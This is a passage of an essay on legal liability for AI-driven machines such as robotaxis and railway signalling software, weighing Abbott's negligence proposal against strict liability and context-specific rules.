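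Under Abbott's proposal, a supplier that could show its machine was safer than a reasonable person would be liable only for negligence. The court would judge the machine's act rather than its design, and the supplier would still have to pay if a reasonable person would have avoided that act. A later book chapter, *Reasonable Robots* (2020), argues that judging the act would also be simpler than judging the design.

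This would treat the two imaginary railway accidents alike. A signaller who sets a signal to green behind a standing train is careless, so software that does the same would also count as negligent, however good its overall record. A robotaxi would not count as negligent if it hit someone whom no reasonable driver could have avoided.

*Liability for Robots* makes a similar case on economic grounds, arguing that a faster switch to robots would probably reduce the cost of accidents dramatically, even if the law could not make the robots themselves safer.

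But American law already treats machines less strictly than Abbott's argument implies, because courts now often judge a defective design much as they judge negligence. *How should AI liability work* dates this shift to influential guidance for judges from 1998. Strict liability also needn't discourage a machine that is much safer than people. Suppose human drivers cause 100 accidents and have to pay for the 60 in which they were negligent. A machine five times as safe causes 20, so even under strict liability its maker pays for fewer accidents than the drivers did. A machine only 10% safer causes 90, and its maker pays for more. Abbott's change would therefore matter most for machines barely safer than people, where the benefit is smallest and the evidence weakest. It would also leave some victims without compensation.

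Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, doubt that any single rule will work for all the harm AI causes. They would choose between negligence, product liability and other rules according to the setting. That seems right for driverless cars and trains. A company that controls a whole fleet can insure against accidents and correct the software, so there is a good case for making it pay without a long argument about fault.

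Abbott's further proposal would reverse the usual double standard. Once computers become safer than people and practical to use in their place, courts would judge people by what a computer would have done. People could still drive, but they would have to pay for accidents that a computer would have avoided, even if they had done their best. This would be harsh on someone who can't afford a driverless car, and harsher still on a train driver, who doesn't choose the equipment in the cab. If automatic braking would have prevented a collision, it would be fairer to make the railway pay, since it could have installed the system.
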